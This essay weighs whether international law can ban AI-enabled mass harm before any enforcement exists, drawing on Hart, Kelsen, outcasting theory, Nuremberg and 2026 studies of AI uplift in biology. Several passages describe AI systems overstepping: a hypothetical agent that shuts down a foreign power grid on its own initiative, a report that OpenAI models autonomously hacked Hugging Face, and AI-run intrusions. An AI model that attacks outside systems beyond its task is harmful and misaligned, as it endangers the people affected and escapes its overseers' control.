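# Prohibiting AI-enabled mass harm before international enforcement exists

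## What does it mean to ban something before anyone can enforce the ban?

International law is the body of rules that states accept as binding on one another. It has no world police force and few courts that can compel a government to appear, so states have often banned an act long before anyone could catch or punish those who did it. Governments must now decide whether to do the same for AI-enabled mass harm, which means large-scale death, injury or destruction in which an AI system gives essential help or acts itself. Some people want states to outlaw it now and work out the inspections and courts later. Others think a ban nobody can check is pointless, or even harmful, because honest states would obey it while dishonest ones broke it in secret.

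### Three cases

The dispute is easier to follow with concrete cases in hand.

In the pathogen case, a person with little laboratory experience makes a dangerous virus with the help of a large language model (an AI system, trained on huge amounts of text, that answers questions in ordinary language) and releases it. No government is involved.

In the infrastructure case, an AI agent shuts down a power grid in another country. An agent is an AI system that uses software tools to carry out a task over many steps, without a person approving each one. Somebody may have ordered the attack, or the agent may have broken into the grid on its own while pursuing another goal.

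In the weapon case, an army deploys a weapon that selects and attacks targets without a human deciding on each strike, and the weapon kills large numbers of civilians.

The cases differ in who is behind the harm: a private person, an army, or possibly nobody a court would recognise as a culprit. A rule that works well for one case may do nothing about the others.

### Five steps that people run together

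When people argue about whether a ban is "enforceable", they may have any of five things in mind:

1. Prohibiting: lawmakers or states adopt a binding rule that makes the act unlawful, whether or not anyone can punish it.
2. Monitoring: somebody collects information that bears on compliance, with or without anyone's agreement. A satellite photograph counts, and so does a journalist's interview.
3. Verifying: the parties to a rule check on one another through procedures they have agreed, such as inspections.
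4. Adjudicating: a court or another body with authority decides whether a particular act broke the rule.
5. Enforcing: somebody imposes a cost on the violator or stops the violation.

Monitoring and verification are especially easy to confuse. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a report by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes malicious operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. This is monitoring rather than verification because Anthropic chose what to look for and what to publish, and was not following a procedure that states had agreed on for checking one another. Anthropic also cut off the offenders, but it was policing its own service, not enforcing international law.

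The distinctions matter because the same objection can mean different things. A critic who calls a ban on AI-assisted pathogens unenforceable might mean that nobody would notice the laboratory, that no inspector could enter it, that no court could try the culprit, or that the country where the culprit lives would never extradite him. Each has its own remedy, and it's far from obvious that any of these problems justifies leaving the act lawful in the meantime.

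The Genocide Convention shows how long enforcement can lag behind a ban. The UN General Assembly adopted it in December 1948, and once it entered into force in January 1951, genocide was a breach of treaty for every state that had joined. Article VI left trials to the courts of the country where the killing happened or to an international criminal tribunal, but no tribunal with that power existed until the UN Security Council set one up for the former Yugoslavia in 1993 and another for Rwanda in 1994. In September 1998, almost fifty years after the Convention was adopted, the Rwanda tribunal convicted Jean-Paul Akayesu, a former mayor, in the first genocide conviction by an international court. States could sue one another under the Convention from the start, but the International Court of Justice, the UN court for disputes between states, did not find a state in breach until 2007. It held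 that Serbia had failed to prevent the massacre at Srebrenica but awarded no compensation. The Convention still has no body of inspectors.

Both camps can cite this history. Because of the early ban, the Rwanda tribunal could apply a definition of genocide that states had accepted decades before. But Rwanda had joined the Genocide Convention in 1975, and its leaders still organised the killing in 1994.

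The steps also don't have to follow the order of the list. With nuclear weapons, an inspectorate came before the general treaty against their spread. *Weapons of Mass Disruption* (Chesterman, 2021) recounts that the United States, Britain and Canada proposed in 1946 to put all atomic power under a single international organisation, but the Soviet Union distrusted their motives and rejected the plan. A less ambitious body, the International Atomic Energy Agency, followed in 1957. Under its founding bargain, states would share the peaceful benefits of the technology and accept a mechanism to ensure that nobody used it for anything else. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which most countries have renounced nuclear weapons, did not open for signature until 1968.

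Chesterman, a legal scholar in Singapore, would like a similar agency to enforce red lines for AI, meaning uses or behaviours that states should forbid whatever their benefits. He concludes from the nuclear record that good norms are necessary but not sufficient. That seems right, but it leaves open how useful a norm is while no such agency exists.

### Where international rules come from

To find the rules of international law, lawyers usually start with Article 38 of the Statute of the International Court of Justice. It lists treaties, custom and general principles of law as sources, and court decisions and scholarly writing as aids to identifying the rules.

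A treaty is a written agreement that binds the states that join it. This is a drawback for AI because a country that is home to a leading AI company can avoid a new treaty's obligations by not joining.

Customary international law is unwritten. A practice becomes binding when states generally follow it and accept it as law. Both conditions are necessary, since diplomats do many things out of courtesy that they don't think the law requires. Custom can bind states that never signed a treaty on the subject. But it usually forms slowly, and states have had little occasion to develop a practice about runaway AI agents, so the question for AI is mostly how far existing customs apply to it.

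General principles are ideas that national legal systems share, such as good faith, and judges use them mainly to fill gaps.

Some rules of international law also rank above others. No treaty or consent can set aside these rules, called jus cogens, and the ban on genocide is the standard example. If two governments agreed to let each other's autonomous weapons exterminate a minority, their agreement would be void under Article 53 of the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties.

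A rule from any of these sources can apply to AI without mentioning it. A ban on killing civilians covers killing them with software, and the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 covers germs that a state keeps for hostile purposes, no matter how its scientists learned to grow them. Article 38 also does not require a court, an inspector or a penalty to exist before a rule counts as law. Some legal philosophers object that enforcement is what makes law different from advice.

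Governments also make promises that they do not intend as law, which lawyers call political commitments. A state that breaks one may lose trust and allies, but breaking it is not in itself unlawful, and the state owes nobody reparation. Governments sometimes put off deciding whether an agreement will be law or a political commitment. In Geneva in November 2026, they agreed to develop an instrument on autonomous weapons within two years and, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026), left its legal nature for later recommendation.

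A promise without legal force can still become law. Chesterman cites the 1975 conference at Asilomar in California, where more than a hundred biologists drew up guidelines for the new technique of gene splicing. They "deferred" experiments that no laboratory could safely contain, which in practice meant a ban, and many countries soon made the guidelines a legal duty or a condition of research funding. He doubts that AI researchers could do the same. Almost all the biologists worked at public institutions, and most of the field's leading people could fit in one meeting. AI development is scattered and competitive, and he thinks any norm would be hard to monitor, let alone enforce.

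### The responsibility of a state and the guilt of a person

One massacre can put a state in breach of international law and make individual people criminals, but the two findings rest on different tests.

Under the 2001 articles of the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, a state is responsible when conduct legally attributed to it, such as an act of its army, breaches one of its obligations. The state must then end the breach and repair the damage. State responsibility carries no prison sentences, and it doesn't require proof that an official intended harm unless the particular rule requires intent.

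To convict someone, a prosecutor has to prove the act and, for most serious crimes, the intent, before a court with jurisdiction over the defendant. The act must also have been a crime when it was committed, under the principle of *nullum crimen sine lege*. One of the plainer arguments for writing bans early is that a court created after the act can still try it, but only if the ban already existed.

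These tests give quite different results in the three cases. In the weapon case, state responsibility is fairly easy to establish because the army's conduct counts as the state's, but it is hard to establish the guilt of a commander who never meant the machine to attack civilians. In the pathogen case, the maker is a murderer under almost any criminal code, but a state is not responsible for a private citizen's crime as such, only for its own failures, such as neglecting a duty to prevent the attack. The infrastructure case is the hardest. If nobody ordered the attack, there may be no guilty person. No international court can try the AI agent itself, and Chesterman warns that it may be impossible to link an AI system to any particular jurisdiction.

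### How much AI helps today

Whether a ban is urgent depends on how much AI increases people's ability to cause mass harm, and the evidence from 2026 is mixed.

Language models' scores on written tests about pathogens look alarming. One widely used test has 322 questions about what has gone wrong in a virology experiment and how to fix it. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* reports that three dozen leading experts averaged 22% on portions of it, novices using language models scored 28%, and the latest models on their own scored between 55% and 61%.

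Results in a real laboratory look much less alarming. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 people with minimal laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet and the leading models of mid-2025, with the safety filters switched off. Participants had eight weeks to attempt five tasks that together model the making of a virus from its genetic sequence. Four of the 77 people with models completed the three core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%), so the models gave no significant help. Both groups rated YouTube as more useful than any single model.

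This is good evidence that a mid-2025 chatbot couldn't turn just anyone into a virologist, but weaker evidence that the models were useless. So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. The researchers put its chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success at about 36%. When they pooled all the tasks afterwards, they estimated that a novice with a model was about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task as one without, with a range from 0.74 (a hindrance) to 2.62 (a lot of help).

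The models in the trial are also old. Analysts at the biosecurity group SecureBio and the American research institute RAND reviewed the participants' conversations, and *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) reports that the models often gave wrong advice and made serious mistakes that 2026 models no longer make. If so, the participants' lack of lab skill was only part of the problem, and a new trial might find that models help more. But this analysis only reviewed old transcripts, so it can't stand in for a new trial.

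Lee, Worland and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?*, tested seven models as agents on choosing and running specialised software for biological design, which normally takes an expert. Many chose a suitable tool about 80% of the time when the question was simple. They did worse when the question was part of a realistic research scenario, and their reliability was mixed when they had to operate the software.

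As for actual misuse, Business Standard's *Anthropic says it blocked AI use linked to biological weapons research* describes five cases that Anthropic disrupted. One researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude about how bird flu adapts to mammals. Such work can help scientists spot a coming pandemic or help someone start one. Anthropic judged that its model gave only limited help. Homeland Security Newswire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1* states that no public evidence shows an AI agent starting a biological weapons project on its own.

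Attacks on computer systems have gone further. In most of the cyber operations that Anthropic describes, AI carried out or coordinated the intrusion, while humans picked the targets and reviewed the results. One group, which Anthropic links to Russian state espionage, targeted more than 20 organisations, including ministries and drone makers. This group wanted secrets, while others wanted data to sell or hold for ransom. The closest any came to physical disruption was when intruders at an energy company claimed they could control the current in car chargers in customers' homes.

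There is also a small precedent for an infrastructure attack that nobody orders. The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that in July 2026 OpenAI's models autonomously hacked Hugging Face, another AI company. The hack was far less serious than a blackout, but it shows that an agent can attack an outside organisation without a human attacker directing it.

Weapons with autonomous capabilities are already in the field. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, citing Reuters, mentions concern about such weapons in Ukraine, Sudan and the Middle East, though the degree of human oversight varies by system.

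The danger is real enough to plan for, and nobody can say how quickly it will grow. RAND (2026) uses this to argue for moving early, because some safeguards take years to build and a government that waits until the risk is undeniable will have nothing ready. RAND has practical defences in mind, such as screening the customers who order biological materials, which stops some orders from the day it starts. The immediate effect of a legal ban is much less clear if nobody can yet inspect, judge or punish. Is such a ban law at all, and does it change how any government, company or person behaves?

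## Is a rule without an enforcer still law?

Whether a rule is law and whether people follow it are separate questions. Legal philosophers call a rule valid if it belongs to the law in force, so that breaking it is unlawful, and say it has efficacy if people mostly obey it. A speed limit on a desert road without patrols is valid even if few drivers obey it. This troubles few people, because the state has police and courts to enforce traffic law in general. International law has no comparable system of enforcement, and sceptics have argued since the seventeenth century that it is therefore not law.

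### Hobbes and the party that goes first

The English philosopher Thomas Hobbes wrote in *Leviathan* (1651) that "covenants, without the sword, are but words". He reasoned that whoever keeps a bargain first has no assurance that the other side will follow. If nobody can compel the other side, any reasonable suspicion voids the agreement. Hobbes concluded that there is no law where there is no common power, and he gave the example of kings, who face one another like gladiators with their weapons raised.

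One worry about a ban on AI-enabled mass harm is that honest states would obey it while dishonest ones cheated. For example, if two governments agree to scrap weapons that choose their own targets, the first to scrap them is exposed until the second follows.

But the worry applies only where breaking the ban brings an advantage. A government gives up little by being the first to renounce an engineered virus that might well come back to infect its own people. Hobbes also thought it foolish to break a covenant after the other side had kept its part. People who unite for their defence will not knowingly accept someone who breaks his word, so he risks having no allies. Hobbes therefore allowed that agreements can have some force without an enforcer, at least among parties who need one another.

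### Austin's sovereign

John Austin, an English legal philosopher, defined law in terms of power in *The Province of Jurisprudence Determined* (1832). For Austin, a command is a wish backed by a threat from someone willing and able to carry it out. He held that law in the strict sense consists of general commands from a sovereign, meaning a person or body that most of the community habitually obeys and that habitually obeys no one else. *Outcasting* (Hathaway and Shapiro, 2011) sets out this theory before replying to modern theories derived from it.

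International law fails this test both because the community of nations is too indefinite a body to issue commands and because no world power exists that every state obeys. Austin therefore classed international law as "positive morality", together with the code of honour and other rules that people set and uphold by shared opinion.

Austin wrote that international rules without an enforcer still impose duties, and that nations keep them partly for fear of provoking general hostility. Hathaway and Shapiro point out that he never clearly required a sanction to be violent. So a treaty against AI-made pathogens could be positive morality rather than law in Austin's sense, and nations could still comply with it very well.

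Whether international law counts as law depends on the definition, which later jurists adjusted. E. C. Clark, writing in 1883, counted human displeasure as a sanction, so international law again qualified as law. In 1946 George Paton thought the decisive step was for a community to regulate self-help. He doubted that nations had taken it, because it was hard to speak of a legal system while every declaration of war was lawful. But the UN Charter, in force since October 1945, forbids states to use force except in self-defence or with the Security Council's authorisation, so his doubt was already out of date by his own test.

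### Hart on being obliged and having an obligation

Austin's definition also leaves out much domestic law, as the Oxford philosopher H. L. A. Hart showed in *The Concept of Law* (1961). Legislators pass laws that bind themselves, whereas commands are normally given to other people. Courts apply customs that nobody commanded. The United States has law but no sovereign of the kind Austin described, because its Constitution limits every lawmaker.

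Hart's more important point is that having an obligation is separate from being likely to be punished. If a gunman demands your wallet, you are obliged to hand it over, but nobody would say that you had an obligation to. A man called up for military service, however, has an obligation to report even if he has fled abroad and will certainly never be caught. Hart concluded that obligations come from rules that people accept as a standard and use to guide their own conduct and to criticise others.

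In chapter X of *The Concept of Law*, H. L. A. Hart argued that having an obligation doesn't mean facing a threat, so the lack of organised punishment in international law can't show that states have no obligations.

Hart agreed with sceptics that human nature makes organised punishment necessary for rules against violence to survive, but only among individuals within a country. Individuals are roughly equal in strength and all vulnerable, so without it wrongdoers would soon exploit everyone else. He thought states were different because a war between them is public, other states may join in, and even the strongest government can't be sure how it will end. States are also so unequal in power that organised force against a strong one might achieve little and be dangerous to attempt.

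This factual part of Hart's case fits some AI-enabled harms much better than others. Other states can usually see when an army deploys autonomous weapons. But if a small group releases an engineered virus, weeks may pass before anyone suspects the outbreak was deliberate. If an AI agent shuts down a power grid on its own, there may be no opponent to deter. The last two cases look more like the crimes of individuals, for which Hart thought organised punishment was necessary. A ban would still create an obligation, but Hart gives little reason to expect people to obey it without punishment.

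Hart also doubted that international law forms a system. A developed legal system has rules for identifying the law, changing it and settling disputes about it. International law in 1961 had no legislature and no court with compulsory jurisdiction over every state, and Hart could find no master rule for deciding what counts as law. He considered it a set of separate rules, each binding because states accept it. Some lawyers think he underrated it even then, because Article 38 of the Statute of the International Court of Justice already listed the sources of international law.

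His doubt matters more for new bans than for old ones. Parliament can outlaw a technology for everyone in Britain by a majority vote, but nobody can do that for the world, so any state could stay outside a new AI treaty.

### Where the binding force comes from

In the Prolegomena, or introduction, to *De Jure Belli ac Pacis* (1625), published during the Thirty Years' War, the Dutch jurist Hugo Grotius considered what makes international law binding if threats don't. He conceded that law has little outward effect without force behind it, but argued that it still matters because just conduct brings peace of conscience, decent people approve of it, and God punishes injustice.

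A modern government has no conscience in the ordinary sense, so Grotius's argument from interest applies to it better than his appeal to conscience. He wrote that a state that breaks the law of nations for a quick gain weakens what protects its own future peace, and that no state is so powerful that it will never need others for trade or defence. This explains why a state might keep an unenforced rule, but a rule can be worth keeping without being law. To explain why agreements bind, Grotius relied on natural law, principles that he thought human reason could discover, including the duty to keep promises.

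Gerald Fitzmaurice, then legal adviser to the British Foreign Office and later a judge of the International Court of Justice, answered the sceptics in a 1956 article on the authority of international law and the problem of enforcement. He argued that a court enforces a rule because the rule already binds the defendant. If the punishment created the obligation, the defendant would have done nothing wrong until punished. In his view, which doesn't depend on natural law, states are bound because they recognise international law as the law of the society they belong to, and a single state can't end that obligation by changing its mind.

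The way domestic law is enforced supports him. A driver who parks illegally must pay a fine, and if he doesn't, an official may impound his car. A judge can discipline an official who refuses to impound it, and perhaps a higher court can discipline the judge. The chain eventually reaches officials whom nobody compels, and they apply the law because they accept it. Domestic law therefore also depends on unenforced acceptance, although far fewer people have to accept it.

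Fitzmaurice's argument is a good one for thinking that a prohibition can bind before anyone is able to punish a breach. But it depends on governments recognizing the prohibition as law, so it doesn't show that a ban would bind the governments with the most advanced AI if they refuse to accept it. Whether a court created after the breach may punish individuals is a separate problem, which the judges at Nuremberg had to face.

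### Kelsen's decentralised sanctions

The Austrian-born jurist Hans Kelsen took a position between the two camps. Like Austin, he tied law to coercion, and in *General Theory of Law and State* (1945) he called it an "organization of force". But he counted international law as law because he thought it had sanctions, namely reprisals and war. A reprisal is a harmful, normally unlawful act that a state may commit in response to a wrong. In this kind of law, which Kelsen called primitive, the injured state carries out the sanction on behalf of the whole community, much as a victim's relatives did in societies that punished murder by blood feud.

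Feuds are flawed because the injured party judges its own case and the weak cannot punish the strong. Governments have also given up much of the force Kelsen relied on. The UN Charter bars war as a punishment, and the International Law Commission's 2001 articles on state responsibility allow only peaceful countermeasures. If a government's AI agent shut down a neighbour's power grid, the neighbour could suspend trade commitments it owed to that government until the attacks stopped. It could use force only if the attack was grave enough to trigger the right of self-defence.

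### Outcasting

Yale professors Hathaway and Shapiro build a general theory on peaceful sanctions like these. They observe that critics of international law usually demand both that a legal system enforce its rules through its own officials and that those officials use physical force. They quote John Bolton, later a US national security adviser, who wrote in 2000 that there was no reason to consider treaties "legally" binding, since no international procedure resembled enforcing a contract in an American court.

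Plenty of older law would fail the same test. Medieval Iceland had courts but no police, and relied on private people to act against outlaws. The medieval Church excommunicated offenders. Hathaway and Shapiro call this method outcasting, which means denying a violator the benefits of cooperation. In their summary, Opinio Juris' *Outcasting* (2011), they insist that it is "much more than simple shaming or shunning".

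Their main example is the World Trade Organization (WTO). When a member breaks the trade rules, another member can bring a case before a panel. If the loser refuses to comply, the WTO authorises the winner to raise tariffs against it. The WTO has no police and collects no tariffs, but it decides when retaliation is lawful. In 2011, its 153 members accounted for more than 97% of world trade.

The theory shows only that law doesn't need police. It assumes, for the sake of argument, that law must be enforced somehow, and it leaves open whether international law is law. It therefore doesn't support the claim that a ban on AI-enabled mass harm would be law if breaking it had no agreed consequences at all.

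States could attach consequences to violations, such as cutting the violator off from advanced chips or cloud computing. Hathaway and Shapiro list three limits of outcasting that apply here. Because it relies on the benefits of cooperation, it can do little to a person making a virus in a private laboratory, who belongs to no group that could expel him. It also favours the powerful, and a country whose AI companies supply everyone else would be very hard to exclude. Finally, it is nonviolent, so it can't stop an attack already under way.

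*The Sovereigntist Premise of Hathaway and Shapiro’s Outcasting* (Opinio Juris, 2011) raises a different concern by questioning the theory's assumption that state sovereignty is still the foundation of international law. This concern matters more for AI than for postal services, because private companies control many of the benefits that a violator could lose. A company such as Anthropic can expel a user faster than a trade panel can rule, but a rival may serve that user instead.

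### Compliance from interest alone

Jack Goldsmith and Eric Posner, two American law professors, leave the definition of law aside. In *The Limits of International Law* (2005) they grant that international law is real and argue that other scholars exaggerate its power. States, they say, have no preference for obeying law as such. When conduct matches a rule, one of four things is going on:

- Coincidence of interest: each state does what it would have done without the rule.
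- Coordination: states want to act alike and the rule tells them how, as when drivers choose a side of the road.
- Cooperation: each state would gain by cheating once, but holds back because the others would then cheat as well.
- Coercion: a strong state makes a weak one comply.

In 1900, the US Supreme Court held that custom protected coastal fishing boats from capture in war. Goldsmith and Posner reviewed the practice as one of their historical tests. They argued that the boats navies spared were mostly not worth seizing, and that navies took boats when they had a military reason to.

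Coincidence of interest may explain why most governments would sign a ban on using AI to engineer epidemics. Autonomous weapons are a cooperation problem, and a ban on them could fail if a state can cheat for long enough before it is discovered. Suppose, with invented numbers, that mutual restraint is worth 3 points a year to each of two states, that a state which secretly deploys the weapons gets 5, and that each gets 1 once both deploy them. Compared with mutual restraint, a state discovered after one year has gained 2 points and loses 2 in every later year, so it is no better off by the end of the second year. If it can hide for five years, it gains 10 points and stays ahead until the end of the tenth. A written rule can still help by settling what counts as cheating, but it doesn't shorten the time to discovery.

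I find this account more persuasive about weapons than about law in general.

"Interest" is such a broad term that if a government obeys a ban because it would otherwise lose allies or an election, Goldsmith and Posner can count that as interest. A defender of the ban can reply that nobody would have punished the government without the rule. Both are describing the same conduct, so statistical comparisons of states with and without a treaty are a better way to find out whether the rule made a difference.

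### Rubio, Pompey and the men with swords

US Secretary of State Marco Rubio expressed a blunter scepticism in a speech on 13 November 2026. He was attacking the International Criminal Court (ICC), which tries individuals for genocide, war crimes, crimes against humanity and aggression. Lewis, in *Rubio assails international court in speech to conservative legal group*, reports that Rubio warned that if the court tried to enforce its rulings against Americans, the United States would answer like the Roman general Pompey: "Stop quoting laws to men with swords."

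In support, Rubio said that Americans had never agreed to submit to the court's authority. He also said, as quoted in the Tribune's *International law is an instrument to advance their interests* (2026), that for a "global elite" international law is "not a neutral body of rules" but an instrument for advancing its own interests. According to Cheslow, in *‘We’re not the United Nations’*, he said that legal objections to the administration's policies had nothing to do with any "real higher standard of justice".

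The consent claim is a serious legal argument with a long history. Morris (2001) describes the American objection that the ICC treaty would violate the law of treaties by binding states that never joined, since it gives the court power over their citizens. Scholars answered Rubio's version of this objection in Just Security's *In Context* (2026), a reply to his July article. They argue that, except in cases the Security Council refers, the court can try Americans only for conduct on the territory of a state that has accepted its jurisdiction, and that state could prosecute a foreigner for the same conduct itself. They add that Rubio, as a senator, co-sponsored a resolution backing an ICC investigation of Russian forces in Ukraine, although Russia isn't a member either. *The ICC Has Real Flaws*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, calls concern about soldiers abroad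 legitimate but says the court has never claimed power over US police officers or border agents.

The consent claim also conflicts with the quotation. If only swords mattered, it would make no difference whether Americans had consented. Rubio's complaint that they hadn't relies on a rule of international law, that a treaty binds only the states that join it. In Plutarch's version of the story, the people of Messana in Sicily had refused to appear before Pompey's tribunal, saying an old Roman law exempted them. They were the ones objecting that a court lacked jurisdiction, and Pompey silenced them.

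In *Laws and Men with Swords*, Nicastro (2026) concedes that Rubio's account has some merit as a description, but he objects to treating law as a weapon. Governments do quote international law selectively. That doesn't make a rule invalid, any more than a politically motivated lawsuit invalidates the statute it relies on, but a government that sees only its opponents' interests in a rule will be less willing to follow it.

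Kimball (2026), in *Marco Rubio Reasserts the Moral Legitimacy of American Power*, defends Rubio by arguing that laws have force only so far as people recognise their legitimacy. Fitzmaurice also based authority on recognition, but the two differ over whether one powerful state can withdraw that recognition at will.

Other critics attacked the quotation itself. David Crane, the first chief prosecutor of the Special Court for Sierra Leone, argues in Jurist's *‘Stop Quoting Laws to Men With Swords’* (2026) that the whole purpose of law is to constrain people who hold power, since nobody needs it to restrain the powerless. He is right about the purpose, but a sceptic can agree and still doubt that law achieves it. Magni thinks the critics missed Rubio's point, but even he, in *Rubio contro i giudici attivisti anche in campo internazionale*, calls the quotation unfortunate because it suggests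 that a state should act outside the law. Near the start of the Prolegomena, Grotius quotes the same general, Pompey, asking whether he should think of laws when he is in arms. Grotius uses the question as an example of the contempt for law that his book was meant to refute.

### How far validity can drift from practice

A milder American scepticism leaves more room for a ban on mass harm. *Don’t Let International Law Get In the Way of Peace and Prosperity* (2026), a speech published by the Office of the US Trade Representative, describes unenforced international law as "some people's aspiration dressed as obligation", but concedes that unenforced domestic law is still law. The speaker, a former military lawyer, also calls the laws of war "non-negotiable floors". He wants mandatory rules to be few and to cover the gravest matters on which states broadly agree. Those criteria might well allow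 a narrow ban on AI-made pathogens, but probably not a long list of red lines.

His test is one of efficacy, whether most nations formally accept a rule and then follow it. Kelsen had given efficacy a more limited role. He thought that a legal order must be generally effective for its rules to be valid, but that a single rule can remain valid while people break it, unless it falls into complete disuse. On this view, a new AI ban could be law from the day it entered into force, even without its own inspector or court, because it would belong to a body of law that states mostly follow. It could still lose its validity after decades of open disregard.

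Hart and Fitzmaurice give good reasons to accept that a rule without an enforcer can still be law, but neither shows that a government tempted to cheat would hold back. Hobbes, Goldsmith and Posner are more useful on that question because they identify when a government gains by cheating.

Rubio himself has demanded compliance with a valid ruling that nobody can enforce. In 2016 an international tribunal ruled against China's maritime claims in the South China Sea, and China rejects the ruling. Jon Duffy, a retired naval officer writing in the Los Angeles Times, recalls that Rubio insisted as a senator that China must comply and repeated the demand as secretary of state in the summer of 2026.

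## Can people be judged under a ban that had no court when they broke it?

The rule against retroactive punishment, *nullum crimen sine lege*, requires that an act be banned before someone commits it, but the court that tries them can be created later. If burglary was already illegal when a man robbed a house, he can't object that the town built its courthouse afterward.

International law makes this harder to apply, because states often forbid something by treaty without calling it a crime, saying who would be guilty or setting a penalty. A later court then has to decide whether a forbidden act was also a crime. The judges at Nuremberg faced this problem over aggressive war in 1946 with a treaty that gave very little detail, while the judges who tried the Rwandan genocide half a century later had a much better one.

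### A treaty against war, without a penalty

On 27 August 1928 fifteen governments, including those of Germany, Italy, Japan and the United States, signed the Kellogg-Briand Pact in Paris. In Article I of the Pact, formally the *General Treaty for the Renunciation of War* (1928), the parties condemn going to war to settle international disputes and renounce war as an instrument of national policy. In Article II they agree to settle every dispute peacefully. By 1939, 63 states had joined.

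The Pact provides for no court or punishment and does not define war. The only consequence, set out in the preamble, is that a state that goes to war to promote its interests should lose the treaty's benefits, so the other parties would no longer owe it peace. Governments also kept their right of self-defence, and the American secretary of state, Frank Kellogg, assured them that each nation alone would decide when it needed to use it.

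Japan broke the Pact about three years after signing it. In September 1931 officers of its army in Manchuria, in north-eastern China, staged an explosion on a railway as a pretext for seizing the region. Kellogg's successor, Henry Stimson, told Japan and China in January 1932 that the United States would not recognise any change made in breach of the Pact. This policy became known as the Stimson Doctrine. It was a mild form of outcasting, since Japan could hold the land but could not get other governments to accept its title.

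According to EBSCO's *Stimson Doctrine*, the League of Nations took a similar position later in 1932, but President Hoover held back for fear of a conflict with Japan, and Japan largely ignored the doctrine. The State Department Office of the Historian's *Mukden Incident* calls the doctrine "incredibly ineffectual" and notes that Japan went on to attack Shanghai. It would take statistics to show whether conquest became rarer in the long run, but neither the Pact nor the doctrine stopped the most aggressive governments in the 1930s.

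### How the Nuremberg judges turned a breach into a crime

In August 1945 the United States, Britain, France and the Soviet Union agreed on a Charter for a tribunal to try the leaders of Nazi Germany. The Charter listed three kinds of crime. Crimes against peace meant planning, starting or waging a war of aggression or one that broke treaties. War crimes meant breaking the rules of warfare, for example by murdering prisoners. Crimes against humanity covered the murder, enslavement and persecution of civilians.

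The defence lawyers concentrated on crimes against peace. They argued that when the defendants went to war, no government had made aggressive war a crime, no statute had defined it or fixed a penalty, and no court existed to try it. The judges answered in the judgment of 1 October 1946, and their argument went roughly like this:

1. *Nullum crimen sine lege* is a principle of justice, and justice doesn't protect a man who attacks his neighbours in defiance of treaties, because he must know that he is doing wrong.
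2. In any case, the Kellogg-Briand Pact had already made aggressive war unlawful.
3. Such a war has terrible and inevitable consequences, so the people who plan and wage it commit a crime.
4. It doesn't matter that the Pact never mentioned crimes or courts, because the Hague Convention of 1907 hadn't either, and courts had punished people for breaking its rules for years.

The Nuremberg judges based their argument mostly on the 1907 Hague Convention. Under its rules, armies may not use poisoned weapons, abuse a flag of truce or mistreat prisoners. The convention doesn't call these acts crimes, prescribe a sentence or set up a court. The main consequence it provides for is compensation from the offending state. Yet military courts had tried individual soldiers for such acts both before and after 1907. In 1921 a German court in Leipzig convicted two naval officers who had taken part in firing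 on the lifeboats of a hospital ship. The Nuremberg judges reasoned that if a soldier could be imprisoned for breaking a rule that specified no punishment, so could a leader who did something much worse. They added that no legislature writes international law, and that treaties state general principles while custom and the courts supply the details.

This shows that a ban can support a criminal trial even if it never used the word "crime" or created a court, but not that every ban can. Custom had supplied the criminal law missing from the Hague Convention, but there was no such custom for aggressive war, because no court had ever convicted anyone of it. The United Nations study *The Charter and judgment of the Nürnberg Tribunal* (1949), written by the Secretary-General's staff, noted this gap and concluded that the judges could not have considered earlier trials necessary. The test for the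 judges seems to have been whether the international community meant to brand the act as criminal.

As evidence of that intention, the judges cited a draft treaty of 1923, the Geneva Protocol of 1924, a League resolution of 1927 and a Pan-American resolution of 1928, all of which condemned aggression as a crime. This evidence is weaker than it looks because the draft never became a treaty, too few states ratified the Protocol for it to enter into force, and the resolutions weren't binding. When governments did write a binding treaty in 1928, they didn't use the word "crime". An opinion from the parallel tribunal in Tokyo, transcribed in IMTFE (2023), concedes the omission but still calls the conclusion that aggressive war was criminal "irresistible". One could just as well infer that governments were willing to call aggression a crime only if nobody could be imprisoned for it.

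### Did the Pact bind Göring or only Germany?

The day before the Nuremberg trial opened, Hermann Göring's lawyer, Otto Stahmer, signed a motion on behalf of the defence. Sellars recounts his argument that the League of Nations had always condemned the state for an unlawful use of force and "never thought of bringing up for trial the statesmen, generals, and industrialists". On this view, Germany had broken a promise and might owe reparations, but no individual German had committed a crime by going to war.

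The defence had some historical support. In 1919 an Allied commission on responsibility for the First World War advised against criminal charges for starting it, and recommended that states create penalties for such acts in future. States still hadn't created any when they signed the Pact nine years later.

The judges replied that "crimes against international law are committed by men, not by abstract entities". The British prosecutor, Hartley Shawcross, also argued that international law had long imposed duties directly on individuals, including pirates and soldiers. Both points are true, and they show that international law can bind individuals, but not that the Pact did. People commit every breach of a treaty, including breaches that nobody thinks should lead to an international criminal trial, such as a trade minister imposing an unlawful tariff.

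Stimson (1947) gave a fuller reply in *The Nuremberg Trial*. By then he had also served as secretary of war, and he was defending his own policy, since he had argued within the American government for trying the Nazi leaders rather than shooting them. He compared international law to English common law, which judges developed case by case. The first person ever tried for murder, he wrote, had no warning except the general feeling of his neighbours. American judges in a later Nuremberg trial went further. In a judgment reproduced by the Mazal Library, they wrote that applying the rule against retroactive law to the decisions of international courts would strangle international law "at birth".

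The comparison explains how courts create law, but it is a poor defence against the charge of retroactivity, because *nullum crimen sine lege* exists to prevent judges from inventing crimes as they go along. Robert Jackson, the chief American prosecutor, made an argument with a similar weakness in his 1949 article *Nuremberg in Retrospect*. He pointed out that most critics agreed there ought to be a law against aggressive war, and he saw no prospect of one if the Nuremberg judgment was invalid. That is a good reason to want the law, but it doesn't prove that the law existed in 1939.

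Stimson was more convincing about fairness. The principle is meant to protect people who would have behaved differently if they had known the law, and he thought the Nazi leaders plainly would not have. They had counted on nobody pursuing them. He largely agreed with the critics that governments before 1945 had seen no legal duty to catch and convict aggressors, but replied that a legal right isn't lost because nobody uses it for a while.

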